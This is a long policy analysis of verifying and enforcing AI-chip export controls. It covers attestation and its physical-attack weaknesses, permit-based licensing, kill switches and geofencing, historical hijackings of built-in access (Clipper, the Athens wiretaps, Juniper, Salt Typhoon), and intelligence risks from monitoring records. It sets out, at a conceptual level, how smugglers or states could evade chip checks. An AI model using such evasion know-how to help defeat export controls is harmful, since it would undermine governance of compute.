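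A government might also get keys through a legal order. An employee of the blockchain company Ritual argues in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of the processors they ship, and that the US could legally force them to hand over keys, but acknowledges that this is speculative. Nertney says Nvidia destroys its copies, but a Chinese inspector has no way to confirm that. An American inspector would have the same problem with keys that Huawei installed.

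### When the owner of the building is the adversary

Chip companies designed attestation for cloud customers, who rent servers and want to be sure that neither the operator's software nor another tenant can read their data. The operator's guards and locked doors help these customers by keeping strangers away from the hardware. Nertney's list of threats reflects this situation, since the H100 design covers software attacks and "basic" physical ones, such as eavesdropping on the connections between components, but excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks.

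Gu and colleagues also exclude opening a chip's package from their analysis, partly because it would probably destroy the chip. That is a strong deterrent to a thief who wants the data on one particular chip, but a state with thousands of identical chips can ruin a few dozen while learning how to do it, then use the method on the rest.

If a state owns the building where the chips are kept, its guards can keep inspectors out while it works on the hardware for months without witnesses. A distant verifier sees only the replies the state chooses to send. O'Gara and colleagues stress that most chip security aims to protect users, whereas monitoring has to work even when the user is the attacker. They add that the tools manufacturers use to find faults in chips also help people who want to alter them, and that some of this equipment is getting cheaper.

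Ansari distinguishes adversaries by their resources. Companies trying to avoid a rule will mostly look for weaknesses in software, and existing protections can in principle stop them. Well-funded groups outside government can carry out selective physical attacks. States have specialised laboratories, but Ansari worries more that they could insert a backdoor during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run. China would worry about this with American-designed chips, and the United States would worry about it with Huawei's.

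In October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a current server could break the attestation of the latest Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reported that attestation of Nvidia GPUs failed too, because it relies on a protected environment that the server's processor provides.

This is different from reading the secret inside the GPU. A location check that used only the GPU's own signature might not fail in the same way, but any system that relies on the processor's attestation of the GPU would share the processor's weakness.

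Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In guidance on related attacks published weeks earlier, Intel (2025) advised anyone relying on a platform's reports to understand how well its owner protects it physically. AMD gave a similar answer in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations. Neither company ever promised protection against this kind of attacker, but an owner with physical access is the main concern for chip monitoring.

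Later fixes have been partial. Intel recommends a memory-integrity option on some recent processors for extra protection against one of the related attacks. The option uses memory space normally reserved for correcting errors, so operators give up some reliability, as Intel (2026) acknowledges. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed a different flaw that also required physical access. AMD had issued firmware updates for it, even though it considered the attack outside its threat model. The Ritual employee argues that no update can repair the weakness behind the October 2025 findings. If so, the weakness will last as long as the hardware does.

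Intel is also working on a way to show who controls a machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. According to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, the company has released a first tool that extracts the identities such statements need. A verifier could use the statements to accept reports only from owners whose physical security it trusts. This would help a customer confirm that a server is in a Google data centre. A statement adds little if the named owner is the suspected smuggler, or a government checking its own compliance.

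### Tamper evidence, rollback protection and revocation

Even if a determined owner can eventually get into a chip, its designer can try to make the intrusion leave traces. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-evident if it lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but does not prevent it. A tamper-respondent device reacts on its own, for example by erasing its keys when someone opens the case. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for checking states, since the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on roughly the same standard when it inspects nuclear sites.

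O'Gara and colleagues describe a design that derives a key from tiny manufacturing variations in an enclosure around the hardware. Opening the enclosure changes those variations, so the device can no longer reconstruct the key, even if it had no power when the enclosure was opened. This avoids a weakness of electronic sensors, which stop working when a chip is in a crate without a battery.

Engineers developed most of these methods for smart cards and other small devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to let heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Technicians also need to replace broken parts. False alarms are another problem. If each of 10,000 enclosures gave one false alarm every ten years, the operator would get about 1,000 a year. If every alarm erased a key, the operator would lose working chips at that rate and have a strong reason to ask for less sensitive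 sensors.

Tamper evidence also requires someone to look at the chip. US inspectors cannot examine one that has reached Shenzhen, but they might still find the device left in Malaysia to respond to checks in its place, or ask the owner to send in the original chip. Tamper evidence deters only an owner who wants to avoid discovery, though the other side would still learn from it that the agreement had broken down.

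In a rollback attack, a chip's owner reinstalls old firmware containing a flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed. The manufacturer signed that firmware, so it still passes a signature check. A common defence is a counter in the chip that can only go up and that sets the oldest version the chip will accept. The verifier can also reject reports that show an outdated version. These measures protect only against flaws the manufacturer knows about. An owner can also refuse to update, in which case the chip fails attestation but keeps working.

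Revocation cancels a certificate so verifiers stop accepting signatures that depend on it. It works well for a single stolen chip key, but only if someone discovers the theft, and a careful smuggler avoids raising suspicion. Nertney notes that a data centre cut off from the internet can verify reports locally but may use an outdated list of cancelled certificates.

Revoking a whole product line would also cut off honest owners, so the manufacturer would probably release a fix and set a deadline for installing it. If a software-signing key is stolen, the manufacturer has to make every chip stop accepting it, and any chip that misses the change will still run code signed by the thief. Revocation also gives power to whoever runs it. Nvidia runs the service for its own chips and is subject to US law, so the US government might be able to press it to declare a Chinese data centre's chips untrustworthy.

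### How much one report proves, and how much a thousand do

One valid report is good evidence when the adversary is a smuggler who has only moved labels around, as in the alleged Super Micro scheme, but weak evidence when a state laboratory has had the chip for a year.

Collecting more reports helps a verifier only if the reports could not all be false for the same reason. Suppose a verifier receives reports from 1,000 chips and thinks each has a 1 percent chance of being false because someone copied that chip's key. If the thefts are independent, the verifier should expect about ten false reports, and the chance of more than 30 is well under one in a million. Suppose instead that there is a 1 percent chance that a shared flaw has let someone forge every report. The expected number of false reports is still ten, but there is a 1 percent chance that the verifier is wrong about the entire fleet.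 Another 1,000 reports from the same product line would not reduce that chance.

Comparing reports can reveal that a chip's key has been copied. If a device in Malaysia responds with the copied key while the original chip responds from Shenzhen, the same identity appears in two places at once. A careful smuggler would avoid this by keeping the original chip off the verifier's network, so that only the copy responds.

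O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying chip designs, so that breaking one design exposes only part of the stock. They also point out that operators replace AI chips every few years, so attackers have to start again if each new generation fixes the weaknesses of the last. The Ritual employee says that if many independent operators run the same computation, a single honest one can reveal that another's result is wrong. But every additional operator that holds secret data is another place it could leak from.

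An inspector checking Chinese data centres under an agreement would have little of this independence, since one government could control all the buildings. A Chinese inspector in the United States would face a similar problem. Physically examining a few chips may then add more confidence than collecting thousands more signatures. As with random return requests, a small sample can expose widespread cheating. If the host had replaced 5 percent of 10,000 chips with devices holding copied keys, an inspector who examined 60 chips at random would have only about a 5 percent chance of missing every replacement. This assumes that the host has no time to swap the real chips back and that the examination can tell them from good copies.

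## Remote disabling, and past cases of built-in access turned against its owners

Timing checks and attestation provide information about a chip, but the chip keeps working whatever the results. A control mechanism makes the chip's operation depend on a message from outside. Ansari classes such mechanisms separately, as enforcement, and judges that the versions built into chips still need research and development.

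Suppose a landmark server in Singapore breaks down for a week. If the server only measures chips' locations, investigators lose a week of records, but if chips need its approval to run, every chip whose approval expires that week stops working.

### Offline licensing step by step

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds an unexpired signed permit. The scheme is "offline" because the chip needs no constant connection, and its owner can collect the permit by email. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a simple version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update:

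1. The owner sends the regulator each chip's identity number, and possibly its location and purpose.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a permit for each chip. The permit contains the chip's identity number, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work.
3. The owner loads the permit. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public number, which is stored in its firmware. It also checks that the permit is meant for this chip and has a higher serial number than any it has used before.
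4. The chip records the serial number, so that nobody can use the permit twice, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
5. As the chip runs, a counter subtracts each cycle. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another permit.
6. If it finds none, it does no more work until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's sample permit allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for a data-centre GPU, the permit would last about 590,000 seconds, or just under a week. A permit lasting a month would need about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles.

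A chip could also slow down at expiry instead of stopping. Ansari cites a RAND design in which an expired GPU falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. RAND compared the idea to Intel On Demand, which already sells customers permits to unlock features of their processors.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they roughly track the time a chip is in use. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a chip could count, such as energy or data moved to memory. Counting several would make tampering harder, because a slowed counter would no longer match the others.

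Memory limits how short the permits can be. The chip has to record used permits somewhere its owner cannot rewrite. Petrie suggests microscopic fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each permit used up one fuse, monthly permits would use 60 fuses over five years, and weekly permits would use 260. Longer permits need fewer fuses but let a smuggled chip run for longer before it stops.

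In Petrie's design, a chip also loses the rest of its allowance when its power goes off. Honest owners would lose up to a month's allowance in a power cut, but the rule would also hinder smugglers, who have to unplug a chip to move it and would then need a new permit on arrival.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, because public documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary security features. He acknowledged that the firmware version would not withstand physical attacks. A more secure version built into new chips would take two to four years.

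### Stolen permit keys and refused renewals

If a rival stole the regulator's signing key and used it to sign permits for smuggled chips, the regulator might not notice, because the chips check their permits without contacting anyone. Petrie suggests requiring owners to prove which permits their chips have used before they receive more. This could expose forged permits in a data centre that still reports to the regulator, but a chip owner in Shenzhen with an unlimited supply of forgeries has no reason to report.

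To stop other people's chips, the rival would have to block genuine permits instead. If chips ran continuously on monthly permits with evenly spread renewal dates, about half would stop within 15 days and the rest within 30.

Owners could protect themselves from sabotage by keeping spare permits, but Petrie wants regulators to prevent stockpiling, since an owner with a year's supply could ignore a refusal for a year. A regulator could allow perhaps two weeks' supply, which would cover most breakdowns but delay stopping a smuggler by two weeks.

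A government that controls permit renewals can stop chips from working by refusing to renew their permits, without breaking into any system. Petrie considers this useful because a regulator could refuse permits for chips that inspectors found missing, or delay permits more widely if a developer discovered that a model had very dangerous capabilities. But the US government could use the same power in a trade dispute, by withholding renewals from Malaysian data centres until Malaysia's government gave way. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that gives one country this leverage, and considers the political objection harder to overcome than the technical ones.

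Petrie suggests requiring each permit to be signed by several regulators, either all of them or a fraction such as two-thirds. If two of three regulators had to sign, a thief would need two keys to forge a permit, and two regulators would have to refuse before any chip stopped. If all three had to sign, the thief would need three keys, but any one regulator could stop every chip by refusing.

This compromise would not work between the United States and China alone. If either government's signature were enough, neither could restrain the other, and if both were required, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. They would need a third party whose signature both accepted, and Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

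### Kill switches that act on command

A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely. One form is offline licensing, where the chip stops working if it doesn't receive a new permit. Another form would let the chip run until it received a signed command to stop.

Stealing the keys to a command switch would have nearly the opposite effect from stealing a permit key, because the thief could immediately stop every chip the command could reach. A failure of the command system would be harmless, since chips that received no command would keep running. But smugglers could defeat the switch by keeping their chips off the internet, so it would work best against honest owners with well-connected data centres. That makes it a poor tool for export enforcement, even without the risk of theft.

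Petrie has also designed switches built into the chip's circuits. According to Ansari, thousands of small security blocks would each control a piece of essential logic and stop it when the chip's permit ran out. Each block would need up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use up to 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. A smuggler would have to defeat many separate blocks, whereas a firmware check might have a single weak point.

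The public number used to check permits would be hardwired, so if someone stole the matching secret key, the manufacturer could not update existing chips to reject permits signed with it. A spare public number built in at the factory would help, unless the thief had also stolen its secret key.

### Geofencing

Geofencing makes a chip's operation depend on its location. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that determines its own location and restricts its own operation if it is in a country under export controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends geofencing and periodic authorisation as supplements to export controls, but acknowledges that neither would give perfect security.

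An automatic geofence could disable a chip when it appears to be in China, or whenever it cannot be confirmed to be somewhere else. A smuggler can evade the first rule by blocking the signals that would reveal the chip's location. The second rule is much harder to evade, but it also disables chips in permitted locations if their replies are slow or missing. Under a location check alone, those failures lead to further enquiries, but a geofence would shut down working computers.

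A rival could exploit the second rule without any keys. O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers could flood landmark servers with traffic until they stop responding, and chips that depended on those servers would then stop too. If the rival seized a landmark's signing key, it could falsely certify that chips in Shenzhen were in Singapore and keep them running.

The US government could remove a country from the list of permitted countries overnight, and chips already installed there would stop working at their next check. China could build the same function into the chips it exports, with its own list. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that if the United States treated AI chips like fissile material, China might follow. That would help if both wanted to keep chips from terrorists, but it could also leave other countries with some chips that the US could switch off and others that China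 could.

### The Clipper chip, 1993–94

No government is known to have put a permit system into AI chips, so the best evidence about the risks comes from other equipment with built-in access. In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with a cipher designed by the National Security Agency (NSA). Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's secret key, and investigators with a wiretap order could combine the halves to decrypt calls. The chip sent the key for each call in an encrypted data field, and the receiving chip would not decrypt a call without a valid field.

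Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls testing this safeguard as a researcher at AT&T. The NSA gave him a sample of a related device and agreed to let him publish his results. In 1994 he found that a user could produce a field that the other chip would accept but investigators could not use. Two users could therefore use the government's strong encryption without giving it access to their messages.

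The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency, replied in June 1994. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* said that calls remained as private as before, and quoted Blaze's own estimate that the method could take 28 minutes, too long to set up a phone call. It added that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would use other encryption. That was a fair description of the flaw but an awkward defence of the programme, since it meant that criminals had an easier way to avoid Clipper.

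Blaze's result on the Clipper chip is a precedent for evading a control, not for taking one over. As part of Nvidia's campaign against kill switches, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that Clipper created central weaknesses that adversaries could exploit. Blaze thought the database of keys would have attracted intruders, but he does not report that anyone broke into it.

The programme failed commercially. AT&T had planned to sell a telephone encryption device without government access, but officials persuaded it to use Clipper and promised to buy many of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. No other company made a full product based on the system, and the government had given up on it by the end of the decade. Blaze thinks the programme would have failed even without the flaw, because software was making encryption almost free while Clipper required special hardware.

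He also doubts that investigators lost much. US authorities reported 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, met encryption in six of them and got the evidence in all six. The 2010 figures do not settle the question for later years, because US officials have warned since 2014 that encryption is blocking investigations.

### The tapping of Greek officials, 2004–05

Intruders in Athens took over a monitoring function in Vodafone Greece's mobile network. The network's switches, made by the Swedish company Ericsson, could copy a call to a police line when a court ordered a wiretap. Prevelakis and Spinellis (2007), in *The Athens Affair*, reconstructed the intrusion from parliamentary testimony and technical records.

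Ericsson's system had one part that made the copies and another that let staff enter wiretap requests and kept a record of them. An auditor could compare the copies with the recorded requests and find any wiretap that nobody had requested. Vodafone had not bought the part for managing requests, but a software upgrade in early 2003 installed the copying part anyway, so the company had a working wiretap function without the system for supervising it.

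In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed hidden software that switched this function on for about 100 phones. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, senior military officers, activists and an employee of the US embassy. The software sent copies of their calls to other mobile phones, where the intruders could listen to or record them.

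The intrusion went unnoticed for more than five months. On 24 January 2005 one of the switches began reporting undelivered text messages, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson found the unauthorised software and told Vodafone on 4 March. Four days later Vodafone's chief executive ordered its removal, which probably warned the intruders. Vodafone then lost evidence in routine housekeeping, when it destroyed visitor records from one site and an upgrade erased some access logs.

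The Greek communications regulator fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not identify the intruders or establish how much they had heard. A Greek prosecutor later issued an arrest warrant for an alleged CIA agent, according to a headline in a reading list from the podcast Darknet Diaries, but the warrant does not prove the allegation. If the allegation is true, an ally of Greece misused the access, which matters for countries that would trust an allied government to control their chips.

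### Juniper's altered firewalls, 2008–15

Intruders changed even less at Juniper Networks, an American company whose firewalls protect private network connections, including some of the US government's. In 2008 Juniper added a random-number generator designed by the NSA. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) traces what happened next through dozens of versions of the firewall software.

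The generator used a public value that might have a matching secret. Anyone who knew such a secret could decrypt traffic protected by the firewalls without leaving a trace on them. Juniper chose its own public value and has not explained how. Nobody outside the company can tell whether anyone knew the matching secret, or whether Juniper meant to create a way in. Checkoway and colleagues concluded that, whatever its purpose, the design worked like a system for authorised access, in which the public value determined which secret gave access.

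By September 2012, someone had got into Juniper's source code and replaced that value with another. Juniper then distributed the altered software to its customers for more than three years. Whoever made the change could presumably decrypt the traffic, and anyone who held the old secret no longer could. Checkoway and colleagues tested this by buying one of the firewalls, installing a value of their own and decrypting connections to it.

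Juniper told customers in 2013 that its software used the generator safely, but the protective step it described never ran, and an accredited laboratory had certified the product without noticing this. The altered generator's output looked as random as before, so testing the firewalls from outside could not reveal the change. Juniper found the change in an internal code review and disclosed it in December 2015, together with a separate hidden password that gave administrator access. Its first repair restored the old value instead of removing the generator.

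The evidence about who did it comes mostly from unnamed people. Juniper told members of Congress in 2020 that a national government, which it did not name, had converted the NSA's mechanism, according to Claims Journal's *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About 'Back Doors' in Tech Products* (2020). A person familiar with the investigation told CyberScoop that the methods pointed to hackers sponsored by China. Bloomberg reported in 2021, in an article copied to the BreachExchange mailing list, that the hackers belonged to APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's inquiry and an internal document. Bloomberg also reported that the Pentagon had insisted on the generator.

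How much traffic the intruders read is unknown. The US government may not have learned much from the case. The NSA told Senator Ron Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report, but said two years later that it could not find the report.

### Salt Typhoon and US wiretap data

US law requires telephone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps, so their networks hold information about whom the government is watching. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several of these companies. The hackers, whose campaign became known as Salt Typhoon, stole customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders. Reuters' *China-linked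 hackers stole surveillance data from telecom companies, US says* (2024) describes this information as surveillance data intended for American agencies.

The agencies gave few details about the intrusions or how they had discovered them. Three weeks later, they still did not know how many victims there were or whether the hackers had kept their access, according to Fortune (2024). The FBI had said the material might point to an interest in foreign-intelligence surveillance, but by then officials thought the hackers had wanted broad access to Americans' communications.

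Salt Typhoon is therefore a clear example of hackers reading data held in built-in access systems, but much weaker evidence that they can take control of such systems. Critics of built-in access often cite the case, but the agencies did not say that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems or ordered wiretaps of their own. The systems did hold valuable records in networks that China-linked hackers could enter.

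The companies' defences had worried people for years. In 2022 the US government was warned that weaknesses in telephone networks were "perilous" (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). The Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, adopted new safeguards after the intrusions but later withdrew them. In September 2026 senators proposed voluntary standards with independent certification instead (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

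A House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data-centre space or network connections in the United States despite earlier crackdowns. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one carrier's network appeared in routes to servers used by Salt Typhoon. This does not show that the carrier took part in the hacking. Chinese experts quoted in *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026) said the accusations had no factual basis.

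### How far the comparison with chips holds

A timed location check has none of the functions that the intruders in Athens or at Juniper exploited. It sends no commands to the chip and decrypts nothing. Supporters of the Chip Security Act make this argument in *Separating Fact From Fiction*, and the bill states that it does not require kill switches or geofencing. A rival that took over every landmark server could read and falsify locations, but that alone would not let it stop a chip or see what the chip was computing.

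The supporters also argue that a software update would add no new hardware vulnerabilities. That may be true, but it could add software vulnerabilities, and in both cases the intruders altered software. A location program has to accept messages from a network and request signatures from the chip. A flaw in the program could let an intruder into the machine, and the damage would depend on what else the program could access.

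This added risk seems modest, because Nvidia's chips already run signed firmware that the company can update. Petrie notes that Nvidia already limited what its chips could do in 2021, when it introduced restrictions on cryptocurrency mining. A location check would add another program to protect, but an intruder who controlled Nvidia's release process could already try to distribute firmware that disabled chips.

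A permit system would add much more. The chip would already contain the code for stopping it and the regulator's public number, which determines whose permits the chip accepts. Checkoway and colleagues note that an intruder normally has to make large, noticeable changes to add secret access to a product, but at Juniper changing a few values was enough. If an intruder replaced the regulator's number before Nvidia released new firmware, Nvidia would sign the altered version and publish its fingerprint as correct, so attestation would approve it. Customers might notice when their genuine permits stopped working, unless the altered firmware accepted those too.

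The Greek case is a warning against installing such a function before anyone plans to use it. O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to develop tools now so that governments can decide later whether to adopt them. Research and prototypes need not expose anyone to this risk. But if manufacturers shipped chips with a dormant permit system, data centres could, like Vodafone, have a powerful function installed that nobody was monitoring.

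These cases show that capable intruders look for built-in access and sometimes succeed, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a takeover of AI chips is. They are well known because something went wrong, and many telephone companies have wiretap systems with no publicly known misuse. But other intrusions may have escaped notice, since the Greek interception came to light through undelivered text messages and the Juniper change took more than three years to find.

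### The case for permits and the case against

The main argument for permits is that they could stop a smuggled chip without anyone having to find it. A location check might show that a chip has gone missing, but US agents cannot seize it in Shenzhen. Without new permits, the chip would become useless or very slow. Smuggled chips would also sell for less, since few buyers would pay full price for one that might stop working within a month.

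This argument works only if the regulator knows which permits to refuse. A permit is a small file, so a front company in Malaysia could apply for one and email it to China. In the Super Micro case, the company that allegedly posed as the final customer could have done this for every server it bought. Petrie acknowledges that smugglers could submit false applications. Permits therefore need some other check, such as a timed reply before each renewal. If that check had been required and no permits had been stockpiled, the servers allegedly sent to China in spring 2025 would have needed new permits on arrival and would have failed the check. The regulator would still have needed a reliable way to detect that the servers had moved, though it would not have had to pursue them.

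Permits might also allow more trade. Petrie argues that chip companies could sell to customers that export controls would otherwise exclude. O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue that the United States could allow sales to countries where it fears diversion if it were confident that diverted chips would stop working. They also think enforcement built into chips could help countries trust each other to keep an agreement. But a government would have to be very confident in the permit system before relaxing its controls, and a state with its own laboratories could attack that system physically.

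Honest owners would bear much of the burden. A three-month training run on 10,000 chips with monthly permits would require 30,000 renewals. If one renewal in 10,000 arrived late, the run would lose a chip about three times, and each loss could interrupt the work of all the others. Storing a spare permit on each chip would prevent most of these interruptions but would also give smugglers more time.

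Nvidia has publicly made a broader objection, pointing out that its GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic systems and comparing a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The comparison describes the loss of control well, but a permit rule need not cover medical scanners. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, so a government could limit the rule to a very small part of the market.

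It could limit the rule further, to exported chips. Data centres in the United States would then keep running if a rival seized the permit system, although American companies' sites abroad could still be shut down. This would leave a gap in enforcement, since smugglers could buy chips inside the United States and ship them out without permits. A government worried mainly about takeover should probably accept that gap, because smuggling adds to China's computing capacity gradually, while a hostile shutdown could remove much of America's within a month.

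## What monitoring records reveal to an adversary

A monitoring system without a kill switch can still harm its owner, because it stores data that a rival might steal. China-linked hackers have already copied surveillance data from American telephone companies. The harm from a similar theft of chip records would depend on what the records contain and how much the rival could have learned without them.

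### The records each tool creates

Exporters file shipment details electronically before goods leave the United States. BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can read these filings, but the government does not publish them, partly for national-security reasons. Avellar and Grunewald point out that adding up the filings gives total past shipments, not what a data centre holds today. They suggest that BIS could require owners to keep inventory logs. BIS already requires this of some data centres with special approval, which also report to it twice a year.

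An inspection would create more records. In Avellar and Grunewald's plan, the owner prepares for the visit by uploading its export licence, a list of serial numbers, shipping logs, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. BIS could build an online platform where AI models review much of this material. That would save staff time, but it would also put documents now spread across many companies in one place. If private auditors did the checking, an adversary could also reach the documents by compromising an auditor's account.

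Cloud companies hold different records. In "know-your-customer" checks, a seller investigates who owns a buyer and what its business is. Avellar and Grunewald also propose audits of how much computing capacity a cloud company provides to its customers.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before starting a large training run for a highly capable model, and the cloud company would confirm the notice before granting access to the chips. It also describes tamper-detecting meters that would record chips' energy use and communication patterns over time.

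| Record | Likely contents | What an intelligence service could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Serial numbers, models, owners, delivery addresses | The size and site of a cluster, and how fast it is growing |
| Location log | The time of each reply and the maximum distance | A chip's region, moves between regions, and when chips go silent |
| Rack map | The position of each machine | Which hall holds the newest chips |
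| Power, temperature and network readings | Energy use, heat and traffic over time | When a large job starts, stops or breaks down |
| Cloud customer file | Owners, declared purpose, rented capacity | Which companies or agencies depend on a site |
| Training-run report | Developer, site, planned size and dates | When a developer may have a new model |

### Combining the records

Suppose a spy obtains the registry entry and power log for a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100s. Each chip draws up to about 700 watts, or about 7 megawatts (MW) in total. The log shows the chips' power use jumping from 2 MW to 6.5 MW on 1 March and staying there for 60 days, apart from a few short interruptions. This looks like training, because the power used to serve users usually rises and falls over the day.

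The registry lets the spy estimate the size of the run. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training software might achieve 40 percent of that. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

The spy can compare this total with estimates for known models. When the load falls at the end of April, the developer has probably finished a model worth stealing. A saboteur would prefer to act earlier, while an interruption could still delay the run. The spy could not tell from the power log alone whether the developer did one large run or several smaller ones, but network readings might show this, and the customer file would name the developer.

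Missing entries can be revealing too. If the registry lists 5,000 chips delivered to a defence contractor and the location log has no entries for them, the contractor probably has an exemption for secret work. The government could leave those chips out of the registry as well, but then it would need another way to prove that nobody had diverted them.

### American and allied sites in the same database

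The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group that has long opposed encryption backdoors, bases its criticism of location checks on this risk. The US government, its allies and companies that run critical infrastructure can buy the same chips that smugglers want. If every such chip came with location checks, an attacker who found a flaw in the checks might learn where the most sensitive systems are. Tech Policy Press similarly warns of a "global digital footprint" that could reveal these places. Restricting the checks to exported chips would keep most American sites out of the database, but it would still include chips exported to allies, such as any bought by Japan's defence ministry.

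The Center also notes, as Tech Policy Press does, that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. This limits a thief as much as it limits BIS. Chinese intelligence could not learn from a stolen location log alone that an air force was using a chip. It would also need the registry or the customer files, or would have to know already which chips the air force had bought. The Center's warning therefore applies most strongly to a system that stores each chip's owner and location together.

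A timing check is also too imprecise to aim a missile, since it is accurate to about 20 miles at best. The licence application already contains the street address, whether or not anyone checks the chip afterwards. A location log adds evidence that the chips are still in the area and switched on.

### What a rival can see without the records

Defenders of location checks can argue that large data centres are hardly secret. Nvidia and the server makers know where they shipped the equipment, satellites photograph the buildings, and the electricity company knows how much power each site uses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes data centres as large, immobile and mostly above ground. They have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, and the original plan for the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi covered ten square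 miles.

Owners also publish a lot of information themselves. The Russian internet group Yandex and the Russian bank Sberbank have machines in the public Top 500 ranking of supercomputers, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*.

This reply is convincing about the location of a large site but less so about its contents. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) gives a design capacity of 63 MW for Yandex's largest data centre. If each H100-class chip needed 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and cooling, 63 MW would supply at most 45,000 chips. An outsider who knows only the capacity cannot tell whether the site holds that many or mostly ordinary servers, whereas a registry would give the number of chips.

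The reply is weakest for small sites. At the same rate, 500 chips need only 0.7 MW and could sit in a ministry basement, where satellite images would probably not show them. A stolen registry might be the rival's best source of information about these sites.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones directly hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

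Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain attack was deliberate and meant to identify the role of such centres in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026) notes in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the US military runs some of its computing on AWS, but that outsiders did not know whether the strikes had affected it. In September AWS concluded that it could not recover data stored only at two of the sites, though most customers had restored their services elsewhere.

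Iran then threatened a site whose plans were public. On 3 April its Revolutionary Guards released a video about the Stargate campus. The video shows what looks like empty desert on Google Maps and then the campus itself, with the words "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google" (eWeek, *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI’s $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that Iran's target list had grown to 29 technology facilities in four countries (cited in Small Wars Journal, 2026).

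Russia and Ukraine have attacked each other's data centres during their war. Russia began striking Ukrainian ones in mid-September, according to media reports cited by Xinhua. In October Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex sites within about a week, disrupting email, payments and navigation across Russia. On 14 October they hit a Sberbank data centre at Balakovo. Five days later a Russian ballistic missile destroyed a Ukrainian data centre, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

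None of these accounts suggests that an attacker used chip records, and the Russian targets were easy to find. Yandex gives the locations of its supercomputers on its blog. A Russian state news agency reported in 2024 that Balakovo would host the country's biggest supercomputer, which is not due to start work until 2027. An attacker also doesn't need a map of the racks, because cooling units and generators stand in the open. Kahn quotes a researcher as saying that destroying some of the chillers can take a whole site offline.

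The attacks support the view that location logs add little to what an adversary knows about large, well-known sites. The attacks are poor evidence about secret sites, because an attacker can only hit a place it has already found.

An attacker could also use the logs to assess the damage after a strike. KSL reported that neither Yandex nor Sberbank had said whether the drones damaged any supercomputers. An attacker who could read a live location log might find out within hours. If 900 of 1,000 chips stopped replying and 600 of them came back the next week, the attacker would know roughly how well the strike had worked and whether to repeat it.

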